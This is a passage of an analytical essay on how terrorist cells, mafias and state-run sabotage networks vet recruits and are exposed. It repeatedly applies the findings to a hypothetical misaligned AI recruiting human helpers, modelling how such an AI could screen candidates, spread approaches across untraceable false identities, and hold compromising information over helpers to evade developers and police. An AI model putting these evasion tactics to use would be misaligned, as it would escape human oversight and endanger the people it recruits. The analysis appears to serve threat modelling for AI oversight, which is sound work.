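This doesn't quite rule out fear of tracking as a reason for turning volunteers away. Recruiting a reader requires some kind of contact, while a group can publish a magazine without revealing its location. A group that feared surveillance might publish freely and still turn volunteers away, even if it could tell which of them were genuine. The evidence also comes from one group in one country, where men do much of their socialising in private homes. It dates from before most people had years of photographs and conversations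 online for a recruiter to examine. States and gangs have since hired many strangers over the internet, which seems to contradict Hegghammer, though hiring someone for a task requires less trust than admitting him to a group.

The group may also have wanted veterans simply because they could fight. Perkoski and Worsnop (2025), in *Veterans, Novices, and Patterns of Rebel Recruitment*, argue that insurgents want experienced fighters most when they are building or rebuilding an organisation, changing their tactics or competing with rivals. The Saudi branch was just starting, so it might have sought out veterans even without any fear of infiltration. At other times, insurgents often prefer novices, whom they can mould, because veterans expect more pay, bring habits from elsewhere and may not be loyal. A war record is therefore good evidence that a recruit is not a policeman, but it is less useful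 for predicting whether he will obey.

A later group, The Base, did recruit online. Rinaldo Nazzaro founded the American neo-Nazi organisation in 2018. According to ABC's *The Base Tapes*, applicants exchanged emails with the group and filled in an application before anyone telephoned them. They answered questions about their ethnicity, fitness, beliefs and experience with weapons. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Quantifying the Race War in America* (2020) analyses 83 hours of the calls that followed. The applicants already believed in the cause, and 88 percent were under 30. Wilson and Lemieux (2025) found in *Why I Want to Join the Base* that a wish for community and belonging was a substantial motive.

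The callers worried constantly about infiltrators. *Operational Security Concerns*, by Hendry, Loadenthal and colleagues, describes how activists infiltrated The Base and leaked its chats. The group tightened its vetting and moved to new encrypted platforms in February 2019, but a federal agent had joined by June, and arrests followed in January 2020. This is roughly what Hegghammer's argument predicts, because a patient impostor could give every answer the callers wanted. But researchers have the recordings only because somebody leaked them, and a group that vetted people well online would be much less likely to leave such evidence.

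### Family and shared violence in the mafia

Family ties are an older source of trust in mafias. *Cooperation in criminal organizations* (Campana and Varese, 2013) compares them with members' knowledge of each other's violence, which works as shared compromising information. The study covers a clan of the Camorra, the mafia of the Naples area, and a Russian mafia group that had moved to Rome in the mid-1990s. Italian police had tapped both groups' phones for several months. *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (Washington Monthly, 2013), which quotes the article at length, reports 1,370 contacts among the clan's core members and 295 among the Russians.

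Campana and Varese used the transcripts to build networks showing which members were in contact, which were related and which had shared information about violent acts. They then tested whether kinship and sharing such information predicted how often two members were in contact. A talkative boss appears in dozens of pairs, and ordinary statistical tests would wrongly count each pair as separate evidence. Campana and Varese therefore shuffled the members' names within a network many times to see how often chance alone produced a pattern as strong as the real one.

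Kinship predicted contact between members. In the Camorra clan, two members were in touch more often if both were close relatives of the boss, and extended kinship seemed to play a role among the Russians. But shared information about violence was the stronger predictor in both groups. The clan's boss seems to have understood the value of this information, since he required every man in a firing squad to fire at least one shot, which left each able to denounce the others.

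Campana and Varese conclude that criminals will rely on something other than kinship when they can. The phone taps are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Two men who spoke every day gave the police more chances to overhear them discussing a shooting than two who spoke once a month, so frequent contact could make shared violence look important. Trust may also have come before the shared violence, since a man will probably discuss a murder only with people he already trusts. The taps may also understate the role of kinship, because brothers who live in the same house have little need to telephone each other.

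*The dynamics of criminal collaboration* (Calderoni, Lerner and Bright, 2025) avoids part of this problem by using data on meetings as well as calls. The data come from three police investigations of the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, between 2006 and 2011, and include more than 1,500 meetings and about 2,500 calls. For each meeting, the researchers compared the people who attended with thousands of other sets of people who might have met instead. This let them estimate the effect of kinship separately from the effects of clan membership, leadership and earlier contact.

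In their fullest model, groups made up entirely of relatives met at about 4 to 13 times the rate of groups with no relatives, depending on the investigation. For calls, the figure was about 4 to 10 times. They therefore agree with Campana and Varese that kinship matters, but they cannot say whether it matters more than shared violence, which they did not measure. Kinship was not always the strongest tie. People from the same local clan met at 18 to 29 times the rate of people from different clans, even after accounting for family ties.

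Calderoni and colleagues also report that kinship had a slightly stronger effect on meetings than on calls, but once the model includes clan membership, the difference appears in only one of the three investigations. If the difference is real, phone taps would understate the importance of kinship, and Campana and Varese's ranking would be less secure.

### What money attracts

Recruiters can offer money to strangers, with no need for family ties or a shared crime. Jeremy Weinstein argues in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005) that this harms rebel groups. Leaders with money can pay recruits immediately, which attracts people who want the pay and care little about the group's aims. Leaders without money can only promise rewards after victory. They recruit through social ties, which make the promises believable, and the long wait deters opportunists. Weinstein's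 book *Inside Rebellion* describes both approaches. The National Resistance Army in Uganda found politically active students through a secret urban network, while Renamo in Mozambique offered salaries to discontented exiles.

A misaligned AI with stolen money would be an extreme case of the rich rebel group, with plenty of applicants and no social ties.

Forney (2015), in *Who Can We Trust with a Gun?*, objects that leaders can take in money and still keep opportunists out. He studied three civil militias in Sierra Leone's civil war, where diamonds gave opportunists a strong incentive to fight. The research for his dissertation on the same subject, *Managing Militias*, included interviews with more than 150 former members. He found that recruiters who could learn about volunteers from civilians were able to turn away bad candidates even when most volunteers were opportunists.

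The two arguments are compatible, because money affects who applies and screening affects who gets in. Suppose that a wage attracts 100 volunteers, of whom ten are committed to the cause. If the recruiters accept nine of those ten and wrongly accept nine of the 90 opportunists, half of their new members will be committed, compared with a tenth of the applicants. If they wrongly accept only one opportunist, nine members in ten will be committed. (The numbers are invented.)

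Sierra Leone's militias began as allies of the government, so a recruiter could ask a village about a young man without worrying that someone would call the police. If recruiters for a secret group such as al-Qaeda had asked a whole neighbourhood about a candidate, they would have revealed their interest in him to everyone there, including any informants.

### The signs compared

The table gives a rough estimate for each of the main signs these groups used, assuming the AI works only over a network.

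| Sign | Could the AI check it in a person? | Could the AI offer it? | Could a mimic fake it with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Partly, from records | No, it could only pose as a relative | Documents and voices, but not a family's memories |
| Vouching | Only through someone it already trusts | Only through an earlier helper | Yes, if the referees exist only online |
| Shared danger | Records and stories | Hardly, since few of its risks are visible to a helper | The stories, but not living witnesses |
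| Reputation | Yes, where people have written it down | Yes, for prompt payment under a lasting false name | Largely |
| Local knowledge | Only what is online, unless it asks someone | No | Not easily among real neighbours |
| Threat of violence | Does not apply | It could threaten, but would need a helper to act | Yes, the threat itself |

Kinship could still help the AI indirectly. If a helper brought in his brother, each would have reason to protect the other, but neither would have any tie to the AI. If one of them faced prison, the other might well urge him to report the AI. Posing as a relative would be risky for the AI, because the real relative could expose the lie with one phone call. A police officer posing as somebody's cousin would face the same risk, however good his forged documents were.

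An AI's first helper would have nobody to vouch for him, whereas the Saudi veterans could vouch for newcomers because they had known each other since the wars. Later helpers could recommend others, but each recommendation would tell one more person about the scheme. A common acquaintance also does not always bring people together. In the 'Ndrangheta investigations, Calderoni and colleagues found that two people who had each met the same third person were less likely to meet each other, once the model had accounted for their other ties. A recommendation also means little unless the person giving it would suffer if it proved bad. An AI or a police force could invent satisfied helpers, so a careful candidate would ignore references from people he could not meet.

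Modern AI has probably weakened signs of shared danger more than any other kind of sign. Much of what the Saudi recruiters checked was verbal, and a language model could now coach an impostor in hymns, weapons and place names in an afternoon. An AI recruiter could use its broad knowledge to catch contradictions in a story, but an impostor could first rehearse with a similar model. Asking for the names of fellow fighters would still be a good test, provided the AI could reach those fighters and had reason to believe them.

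A written reputation is the sign an AI could examine most easily, because it could read years of posts, court records and work reviews far faster than a human recruiter. A long record used to be a safeguard, since few impostors would write posts for five years to deceive one person. A model can now write that many posts in a day, although backdating them is harder unless the impostor buys an old account or controls what the AI can see. The AI could build its own reputation by paying people promptly under a false name, though this would reassure a hired stranger more than a would-be accomplice.

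Neighbours' knowledge of a volunteer is harder to fake and harder for an AI to obtain. The civilians whom Forney's recruiters consulted had watched the volunteers for years, and most of what they knew had probably never been written down. An AI could telephone them or hire a local person to ask, but it would then have to trust that person's answers, and people would wonder who was asking.

Violence protected the Saudi group in a way that an AI could not easily copy. An infiltrator who made a mistake at a veterans' evening in Riyadh risked being attacked by the men in the room. If he made the same mistake in a chat with an AI, he would lose only an account, and he could come back the next day with another. If the AI hired people to carry out its threats, they would be among the most dangerous people for it to approach.

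## How secret groups are exposed: the arithmetic and the case records

Anyone a recruiter approaches can report the approach. If each person does so with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that none of n people reports is (1 − r)^n, which falls quickly as n grows.

| Chance that each person reports | No report in 10 approaches | No report in 50 | No report in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
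| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

A recruiter has to approach many more people than he recruits. If one person in ten accepts, getting ten recruits takes about a hundred approaches. If each person he approaches has a 5 percent chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is 0.6 percent. It would be 60 percent if everyone accepted, because he would need only ten approaches.

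People who refuse and keep quiet do a recruiter no harm, so his prospects depend on how many people accept for each one who reports him. If 10 percent accept and 5 percent report him, he will gain two recruits, on average, before the first report. To gain ten at the same acceptance rate, he would have to lower the reporting rate to 1 percent.

Careful screening can make it less likely that someone reports the recruiter. Al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia talked about old wars for an evening before they asked a guest for anything. An AI could likewise chat with many people about harmless subjects and make its request only to the most promising. To use invented rates, suppose half of those people would accept and 1 percent would report the request. Gaining ten recruits would then take about twenty requests, and the chance that nobody reported any of them would be 82 percent. However, the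 AI's developers could create a fictitious person designed to look promising, who would pass the same screening and always report the request.

### What happens after a report

The formula assumes that people decide independently and that one report ends the recruitment effort. In practice, their decisions may depend on a shared factor, such as how convincing the cover story is. Suppose the story is equally likely to be good, in which case nobody reports, or bad, in which case 10 percent do. The average reporting rate is still 5 percent, but the chance of making a hundred approaches without being reported rises from 0.6 percent to about 50 percent. The recruiter will probably fail early or not at all, and he can't tell in advance which.

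The police may also ignore a report or fail to connect it with others. If they ignored half of all reports, the chance of getting through a hundred approaches at the original 5 percent reporting rate would rise to 8 percent. If they acted only after connecting three reports, it would be 12 percent. Either failure would help a recruiter much more if he needed only a few people.

Even when the police take a report seriously, they may wait a long time before making arrests. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) describes an anonymous letter to the FBI's office in Buffalo, New York, which named eight men who had supposedly attended an al-Qaeda camp. The FBI was watching the men by June 2001 but made no arrests until September 2002, after intercepted emails and a prisoner in Afghanistan had added to the evidence. In another case, a shop employee in New Jersey was copying a customer's video in January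 2006 and saw that it showed men firing what looked like automatic rifles. He talked to his family that night and called the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group, the second partly to check on the first, and arrested the men in May 2007, when two of them tried to buy machine guns.

An AI with a short plan might finish it during such a delay. But investigators could also use the delay by asking the person who made the report to keep talking to the AI and find out whom else it had contacted.

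The recruiter's prospects improve most if a report exposes only one of his false identities. Suppose an AI divides a hundred approaches equally among ten identities. If 5 percent of approaches are reported, each identity has a 60 percent chance of never being reported, so about six of the ten will survive, with about six recruits between them. The chance of losing all ten is roughly one in nine thousand.

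This works only if the identities share nothing an investigator could trace, such as a payment account, a server or a habit of phrasing. If one report in ten led investigators back to the AI itself, the AI would have a 61 percent chance of escaping discovery over a hundred approaches, but less than 1 percent over a thousand. So an AI couldn't keep writing to new people indefinitely.

False identities also work better for hiring strangers than for finding loyal accomplices. A stranger who reports a fictitious employer is reporting what looks like ordinary online fraud. But an accomplice has to know the real aim, so a candidate who refuses can report that a misaligned AI is looking for human help. Developers who believed him might search all their systems, even if he couldn't say which one had contacted him.

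### Leaks from people who are already inside

People who accept can still talk later, and the risk of exposure grows with time. Grimes (2016) models this risk in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to show that very large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have leaked long ago. Let p be the chance that one conspirator reveals the secret in a year, by accident or on purpose. For a group of constant size N, Grimes sets the yearly failure rate at φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance of exposure within t years is then L = 1 − e^(−φt).

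To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each was exposed. In the first, Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA). The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis to observe the disease. The third concerned unsound forensic tests at the FBI's laboratory.

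| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest of the three rates, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Even so, a group could have no more than 2,531 people if it wanted to keep its risk of exposure within 5 percent over five years, and no more than 1,257 over ten. By the same formula, a group of ten would have a 0.04 percent chance of exposure over ten years, or 2.4 percent at the highest rate. If those rates applied to criminals, the police would hardly ever learn about a small gang from its own members.

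For groups that shrink as members die, the original article's graphs wrongly showed the chance that they had already been exposed falling over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equation. The results for groups of constant size did not change, but their formula gives odd results when the group is very large. Because φ can't exceed 1, even a billion conspirators would have a 37 percent chance of getting through their first year without exposure.

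The data are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes counted whole workforces as conspirators, although few of the NSA's 30,000 employees can have known about PRISM. If 300 knew, the leak rate per person was a hundred times higher than Grimes estimated. Hagen adds that nobody can count the conspiracies that never came to light, and leaving them out makes the estimated rate too high. These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

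Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. Grimes's rates may therefore reflect how often honest colleagues discover a secret, rather than how often conspirators betray one. The Tuskegee researchers had published their results in medical journals. A leak also does not always end a conspiracy, because people may not believe it.

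A conspiracy may also need to stay secret only until it achieves its aim. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, used 30 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011 to estimate that a plot lasts 270 days on average, and that 95 percent last between 33 and 750 days. He counted only plots that ended in an attack or an arrest, not those the plotters quietly dropped. A misaligned AI's helpers might likewise have to keep quiet for months rather than decades.

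We can probably learn little about such helpers from Grimes's rates. An official who exposes a scandal usually risks their career and gains nothing, while a criminal who talks may get a shorter sentence.

### Who should hold whose secrets

Compartmentation limits what one informant can reveal, but it also leaves members with less power over each other. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) analyses this trade-off. In the model, a member can give another member incriminating information about himself, which the other can use to punish him if he fails to cooperate. But if the police catch the person who holds the information, they also catch the person it incriminates.

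Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate this with four members, A, B, C and D. A member cooperates once he has confided in somebody, and his cooperation is worth 1 to the group. The group loses 2 for each member the police catch. The police have a one-in-four chance of catching A directly, and the same chance of catching B. If A confides in B, the group loses more only when the police catch B and would otherwise have missed A. The expected extra loss is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, which is less than the benefit of 1, so A should confide in B, and B in A.

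Suppose the police have a chance β of catching C directly, and the same chance of catching D. If C and D confide in each other, each disclosure adds an expected loss of 2β(1 − β). If C confides in A instead, the police can reach C through either A or B, because A and B hold each other's secrets. The police have a 7/16 chance of catching at least one of A and B, so C's disclosure adds an expected loss of 2 × 7/16 × (1 − β).

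Two separate pairs are therefore better when β is below 7/16. When β is higher, C and D should both confide in A or B, who are safer. More generally, Baccara and Bar-Isaac find that members who face similar risks should form pairs or share no secrets, while members who face very different risks should rely on the safest among them.

The best structure also depends on how the police look for members. If they find people through the crimes they commit, the group can give everyone's secrets to one member who commits none. In the four-person example, this person is never at risk of being caught, and the other three cooperate without adding to their own risk, for a net gain of 3, compared with 1/2 for two pairs. Baccara and Bar-Isaac think this fits mafias, whose leaders usually stay away from daily crime. They think pairs are more like terrorist cells, whose members may do little that is illegal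 before an attack.

An AI could easily take the central position. It could hold incriminating information about every helper without introducing them to each other, and the police could not arrest it and offer it a shorter sentence for informing on them. But its developers might find its records, which would expose every helper at once. In the model of secret groups, the central member also has power over the others while they have none over it, and this one-sided bargain makes a newcomer demand a large reward. A helper would face the same bargain with an AI. Because he wouldn't know the other helpers, he also couldn't ask them whether the AI had kept its promises.

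### How terrorist plots came to light

Dahl collected 176 plots against American targets that failed between 1987 and October 2010. The police, intelligence agencies or others outside the plot stopped 128 of them, including 89 in the United States. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of those 89, or 74 percent. Intercepted communications helped in only 11, chance meetings with the police in eight, and interrogations of prisoners in seven. A case could involve more than one of these. Five groups gave themselves away by announcing their plans or making threats.

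A later study, on which Dahl also worked, found a larger role for surveillance. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) examines 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. The authorities or members of the public foiled 82 percent of them at least in part. The researchers identified the main way each of these plots was foiled, rather than counting everything that contributed. This was surveillance in 36.2 percent of cases, an informant in 28.7 percent, a tip from the community in 13.8 percent, and a tip from the family in 3.2 percent. Informants and tips together account for about 46 percent, still more than surveillance.

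Other studies also suggest that ordinary police work and people who notice something play a large role. The Institute for Homeland Security Solutions' *Building on Clues* examines 86 foiled and completed plots between 1999 and 2009. According to The American Prospect, observations by the police or the public led to the discovery of more than 80 percent of the foiled plots, and intelligence reporting provided the first clue in 19 percent. New America, a public policy institute, studied 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism. NSA surveillance helped start only 7.5 percent of the investigations, according to PBS's *NSA surveillance doesn't stop terrorism, report claims*. But public records don't show how the investigation began in 28 percent of the cases, so the NSA's true share could be higher.

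These records suggest that bringing in other people is risky. *Suspicious preoperational activities and law enforcement interdiction of terrorist plots* found that police were more likely to stop plots that involved recruitment or fundraising. In START's data, 14 percent of the plots were the work of true "lone wolves", who had no outside guidance and met no fellow plotters or apparent sympathisers. About 63 percent of the people START classed as definite or possible lone wolves had some success, compared with about 21 percent of all plots.

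Part of this difference may come from the choice of weapon. An attacker needs less help to buy and fire a gun than to build a bomb, and START reports more successful armed assaults and more foiled bombings. Lone attackers are also common outside the United States. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) attributes most of the attacks and plots it covers in the European Union to lone actors or small groups.

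A misaligned AI that acted through software alone would resemble the lone attacker in this respect. Each person it added would give the police another source, and judging by these records, people have been a better source than intercepted messages. But in most of these cases, investigators had to read messages themselves or search them with much weaker tools than today's AI systems. An AI's helpers would also leave more written records than men who met at a mosque or a shooting range.

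### The cases that never enter the records

All these figures describe plots that somebody discovered. Dahl acknowledges that he examined only failed plots, so he can't tell whether informants were just as common in groups that carried out their attacks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 secret groups recruit strangers and 50 rely on old friends. Informants expose 40 of the groups that recruit strangers, and five of the others are discovered by chance. A researcher who studied the 45 known cases would find that informants exposed 89 percent of them, although informants exposed only 40 percent of all the groups. The records would also contain few of the groups that chose their members best.

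The problem is worse for groups that work for profit. A successful terrorist attack attracts attention, so the main gap in the terrorism records is plots that people abandoned without telling anyone. A smuggling ring can succeed for decades without outsiders knowing it exists. A misaligned AI might be more like the smugglers, at least while it gathers money and helpers.

Undercover operations distort the figures in the other direction. START's researchers learned at what stage the authorities discovered 114 plots. In 61 of them, the authorities knew as soon as the plotters began to communicate their intentions. They let 12 of the 61 run to the final stage, mostly with undercover officers who supplied harmless weapons. Some of these plotters might never have found a real partner. *American Jihadi Terrorism* cites civil-liberties groups that suspect such people are fundamentally different from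 terrorists who act without an informant's help. If so, these cases show how easily officers can attract incompetent plotters, but they are not evidence of how well officers can infiltrate a competent group.

Governments also decide which successes to publicise. The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* advises researchers to treat reports of foiled attacks sceptically, because officials may present them in a way that justifies their policies. Companies that test AI systems could have similar reasons to publicise some incidents and keep quiet about others.

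### Mafia members who became witnesses

Piccolo and Immordino observe that successful prosecutions of organised crime, too, often depend on accomplices who cooperate, because the most dangerous people rarely commit the crimes themselves.

Mafias have tried hard to prevent exposure. *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?* (Reuter and Paoli, 2020) describes initiation rituals and lifelong commitments that turn members into a kind of invented family. These work only on candidates who already share the group's values, which limits the choice of recruits. According to *Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson, 2022), the American Cosa Nostra also required an oath of silence and usually murdered members who broke it. Yet Thompson's main sources are FBI files from 1959 to 1977, and the details in them came from confidential informants who were members or close associates.

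In 1991 Italy passed laws that offered shorter sentences and protection to mafia members who cooperated. In May 1992, the Sicilian mafia killed the judge Giovanni Falcone with a bomb under a motorway. Police arrested Santino Di Matteo, one of the men involved, in 1993, and he began to describe the attack. That November, mafiosi kidnapped his 12-year-old son, Giuseppe, to silence the father. They held the boy for more than two years and then murdered him on the orders of Giovanni Brusca, who had set off the Falcone bomb. After police caught Brusca in May 1996, he became a state witness too. He left prison in 2021, after 25 years.

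Di Matteo knew what the mafia did to witnesses' families, and Brusca had enforced the rule of silence himself, but both talked. By the mid-1990s, more than a thousand people were cooperating with the Italian state. In New York, Salvatore Gravano, the second-in-command of the Gambino family, testified against his boss, John Gotti, in 1992. Gravano had admitted a part in 19 murders and received a five-year sentence. He and Brusca had a lot to offer prosecutors because they had risen so high.

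Some members stayed silent even when they faced life in prison, so the prospect of a lighter sentence doesn't persuade everyone to talk. Piccolo and Immordino show that leniency may also make crime more profitable for the bosses, presumably because members who know they can bargain for a lighter sentence will work for less. In their model, the best policy therefore denies leniency to some informants even when they may have useful information. Similarly, promising immunity to people who report an AI might make a few people more willing to do a first job for it.

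The risk that a member will talk therefore depends heavily on whether the police have caught him. Suppose that they arrest one member in ten each year and that half of those talk. The leak rate is then 5 percent a year, about two hundred times the highest rate that Grimes estimated for officials. A group of ten would have a 60 percent chance of lasting one year without a leak, and a 21 percent chance of lasting three. (The arrest and confession rates are invented.)

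An AI's helpers might well talk more readily than mafiosi, because they would have no oath, no shared upbringing and, in most cases, no fear of being killed for talking. Police have already arrested many people whom strangers hired online. But only a loyal accomplice would be likely to know enough to trade information for a lighter sentence, as Gravano did.

### ANOM, the phone service that belonged to the FBI

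In 2018 the FBI arrested the head of Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. A person who had distributed its phones was developing a new one called ANOM, and offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI accepted and also paid the developer. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police had a hidden key attached to every message, so that investigators could read what the users believed was secret.

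The developer passed about fifty phones to distributors in Australia who had sold Phantom Secure phones. The new phones couldn't make ordinary calls, and their messaging service was disguised as a calculator. New customers needed an introduction from someone in the trade and paid a high subscription. Well-known criminals recommended the phone, including Hakan Ayik, an Australian fugitive whose opinion many buyers trusted.

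Police also broke into or shut down two competing services, EncroChat in 2020 and Sky ECC in early 2021. Many of the services' customers moved to ANOM, which grew from about 3,000 active users to about 9,000 in the months after Sky closed. In June 2021 the police revealed the operation and announced more than 800 arrests. They had distributed around 12,000 phones to more than 300 criminal groups in over 100 countries and collected some 27 million messages.

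ANOM's customers used some of the same safeguards as the Saudi militants and the mafias. They bought from people they knew, who sincerely vouched for the phone but knew only that it worked. The high price kept out curious outsiders, but it was no test of ANOM's owner, because the buyers paid it and the FBI received it. ANOM also delivered messages reliably for more than two years, but a genuine criminal company would have done the same, so customers couldn't use its reliability to tell the two apart.

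The FBI could imitate an honest supplier for that long because it wanted information more than quick arrests. It intervened when messages threatened someone's life, but otherwise had good reason to let users go on trusting the phone. Someone who worked for an AI through a screen would also struggle to tell whether it was genuine. Even if it paid promptly for a year and kept every promise, it might be a police operation that was still collecting evidence. An AI would find it just as hard to detect a helper who completed every task and reported each one to the AI's developers.

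ANOM also shows that thousands of experienced criminals will trust a service whose owner they have never met. This counts against the idea that people in danger are too careful to rely on strangers online. But most of the users were talking to partners they already knew, and trusted the phone only to carry the messages. Recruits to an AI's conspiracy would have to trust the unseen party itself. Many might, since ANOM's users were careless about something that could send them to prison, but such recruits might be just as careless about whom they told.

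The criminal groups all used the same kind of phone, so the same investigators learned the secrets of groups that had never been in contact. An AI that directed all its helpers through its own conversations would create the same weakness, however little the helpers knew about each other.

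## Strangers hired online by states and gangs

Al-Qaeda's Saudi branch turned away people who wrote to it online, probably because it couldn't tell believers from police officers. Russian and Iranian intelligence officers and some European criminal networks have the same problem, but they still hire strangers online to take photographs, start fires and sometimes kill.

### Russian sabotage in Europe

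Sahuquillo (2026) writes in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* that the Kremlin lost many of its agents in Europe to expulsions after the invasion of Ukraine. The Kremlin is trying to rebuild its reach, partly by hiring "disposable agents", whom it uses for one or a few jobs and makes little effort to protect.

*More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC, lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people who took part. About 95 percent of them had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. The largest group came from former Soviet states, most often Ukraine, and many of them were refugees with debts or no job. Forty-four of the 172 had criminal records, and 11 were under 18. About half lived in another country and travelled to the target only for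 the job.

All but one did it at least partly for money. Most of the travellers received a few hundred euros. Handlers often began with a simple task for a very small sum, then offered more money for harder tasks, in some cases involving arson or explosives. Russian-backed Telegram channels posing as British far-right groups offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle.

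Many recruits did not know who was paying them. Recruiters approached teenagers on TikTok and Telegram under false pretences and sometimes presented the tasks as a game. In one case, a hired arsonist failed to burn down a house, so the handlers offered a bounty in a white-supremacist group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. But 26 of the 172 supported the Kremlin, and all but one of them knew they were working for Russian intelligence. They often earned several thousand euros, which ICCT attributes to their willingness to carry out more sophisticated attacks.

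The number of failed attempts is harder to establish. The first edition of the list contained 110 incidents up to July 2025. According to UNITED24 Media, 89 succeeded and the authorities foiled 21. Yet Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. Both could be true, because the services keep many foiled plots secret. If they stopped at least 89, the list included fewer than a quarter of the foiled plots.

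The list also misses incidents that nobody has yet traced to Russia. ICCT's second edition added 41 incidents, 29 of which had happened before the first edition's cut-off, so the first edition had missed at least a fifth of the total. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the police rarely find out who was responsible.

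ICCT counts perpetrators rather than arrests, and some of them got away. Three Ukrainians who blew up a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025 went straight back to Belarus. A single plot can also lead to many arrests. Prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland charged at least 20 people over a plot to send incendiary parcels, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The campaign has continued despite the arrests. Acts of sabotage rose 16% in the 12 months to September 2026, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies paper cited in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026).

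### Iranian handlers in Israel

Iranian handlers send Israelis many messages offering money for small jobs. Ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash* reports that a recruit may first be asked to hang up flyers and later to set fire to a vehicle. Prosecutors have filed 35 indictments against about 60 people, some of whom worked in cells of seven or more. Israel National News' *Rabbi Yigal Cohen* cites a police figure of more than 60 cases, which may count defendants rather than indictments.

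International Business Times UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* summarises 2025 figures from the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Prosecutors indicted 25 people that year, the authorities thwarted 120 Iranian espionage incidents, and attempts to recruit Israelis were five times as common as in 2024. The agency wants both to warn the public and to show success, and its figures can't include people who did a few jobs, took the money and went undetected.

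The defendants include soldiers and civilians, Jews and Arabs, religious and secular people. One was a 14-year-old who received about £900 in cryptocurrency. New Lines Magazine describes a group of detainees, most of whom earned no more than a few hundred dollars. None of them had access to classified information. One had to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it, and another had to film a hotel lobby. Most began as unwitting helpers because they believed they were answering genuine job offers.

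Israeli prosecutors say that two other recruits, aged 14 and 16, kept working after they learned of their handler's connection to Tehran, according to Ynet. The Jerusalem Post reports a case in which the main defendant allegedly knew from the outset that he was dealing with a hostile agent. Ynet's *Spies among us* describes the indictment of a 30-year-old man and his 18-year-old partner. He had buried cash, torched vehicles, and recruited her and one other person. Not knowing whom they work for therefore makes it easier for recruits to start, but handlers don't always need to keep them from finding out.

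A recruit who has nothing to offer at first may also become more useful later. Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran* reports the indictment of three soldiers and a civilian for jobs allegedly done before the soldiers joined the army, which involved filming train stations and shopping centres. If the police had not caught them, the handler would have had compromising information about three people in the armed forces.

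### Teenagers hired for violence

Criminal networks now pay young people to threaten, beat and kill, and instruct them online. Riehle (2025), in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*, explains that this lowers the networks' risk and shields them from the police. In April 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a taskforce called GRIMM to deal with it. Sweden leads the taskforce, which includes police from ten other countries, including Denmark, Norway, Finland and Iceland.

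In its first year the taskforce identified more than 1,400 people linked to this trade and made about 280 arrests. ABC News' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* reports that police suspect a Dutch man of driving the getaway car for two minors after a string of explosions in Germany. Police in Sweden arrested a minor over a shooting outside a Dutch prison.

Levesque (2026), in *Reclutados por el algoritmo* ("Recruited by the Algorithm"), describes how the trade divides the work. An instigator orders the attack, a recruiter finds someone to do it, local helpers arrange the logistics, and the perpetrator carries it out. None of them needs to know the others beforehand. In one case, Irish, Ukrainian and Dutch nationals coordinated an attack in a neighbouring country, where local people supplied lodging and weapons. The person who ordered the attack and the person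 who carried it out did not know each other. In Denmark, police arrested people as young as 14 over attempted murders that others had ordered through encrypted platforms.

Recruiters typically win young people over gradually before giving them a criminal role. They offer money, status or a place in the group, though Levesque gives no typical fee. The teenagers count as hired strangers because they know the job is violent, even if they don't know who ordered it. Networks choose minors because the law treats them more leniently.

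Europol's totals cover suspects rather than attacks, so they don't show how many attacks failed. They probably also leave out many teenagers whom national police arrested without the taskforce's help.

### Why the employers can do without loyalty

In the earlier calculation of approaches and reports, one report could end a recruiter's work, but a handler in Moscow or Tehran who is reported loses only an account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he writes to 10,000 people. One in a hundred does a first small job, one in five of those agrees to start a fire, and half of the fires fail, leaving ten that succeed. If 5 percent of the 10,000 report him, the police receive 500 reports, but hardly any will help them find the 20 people who agreed to start fires.

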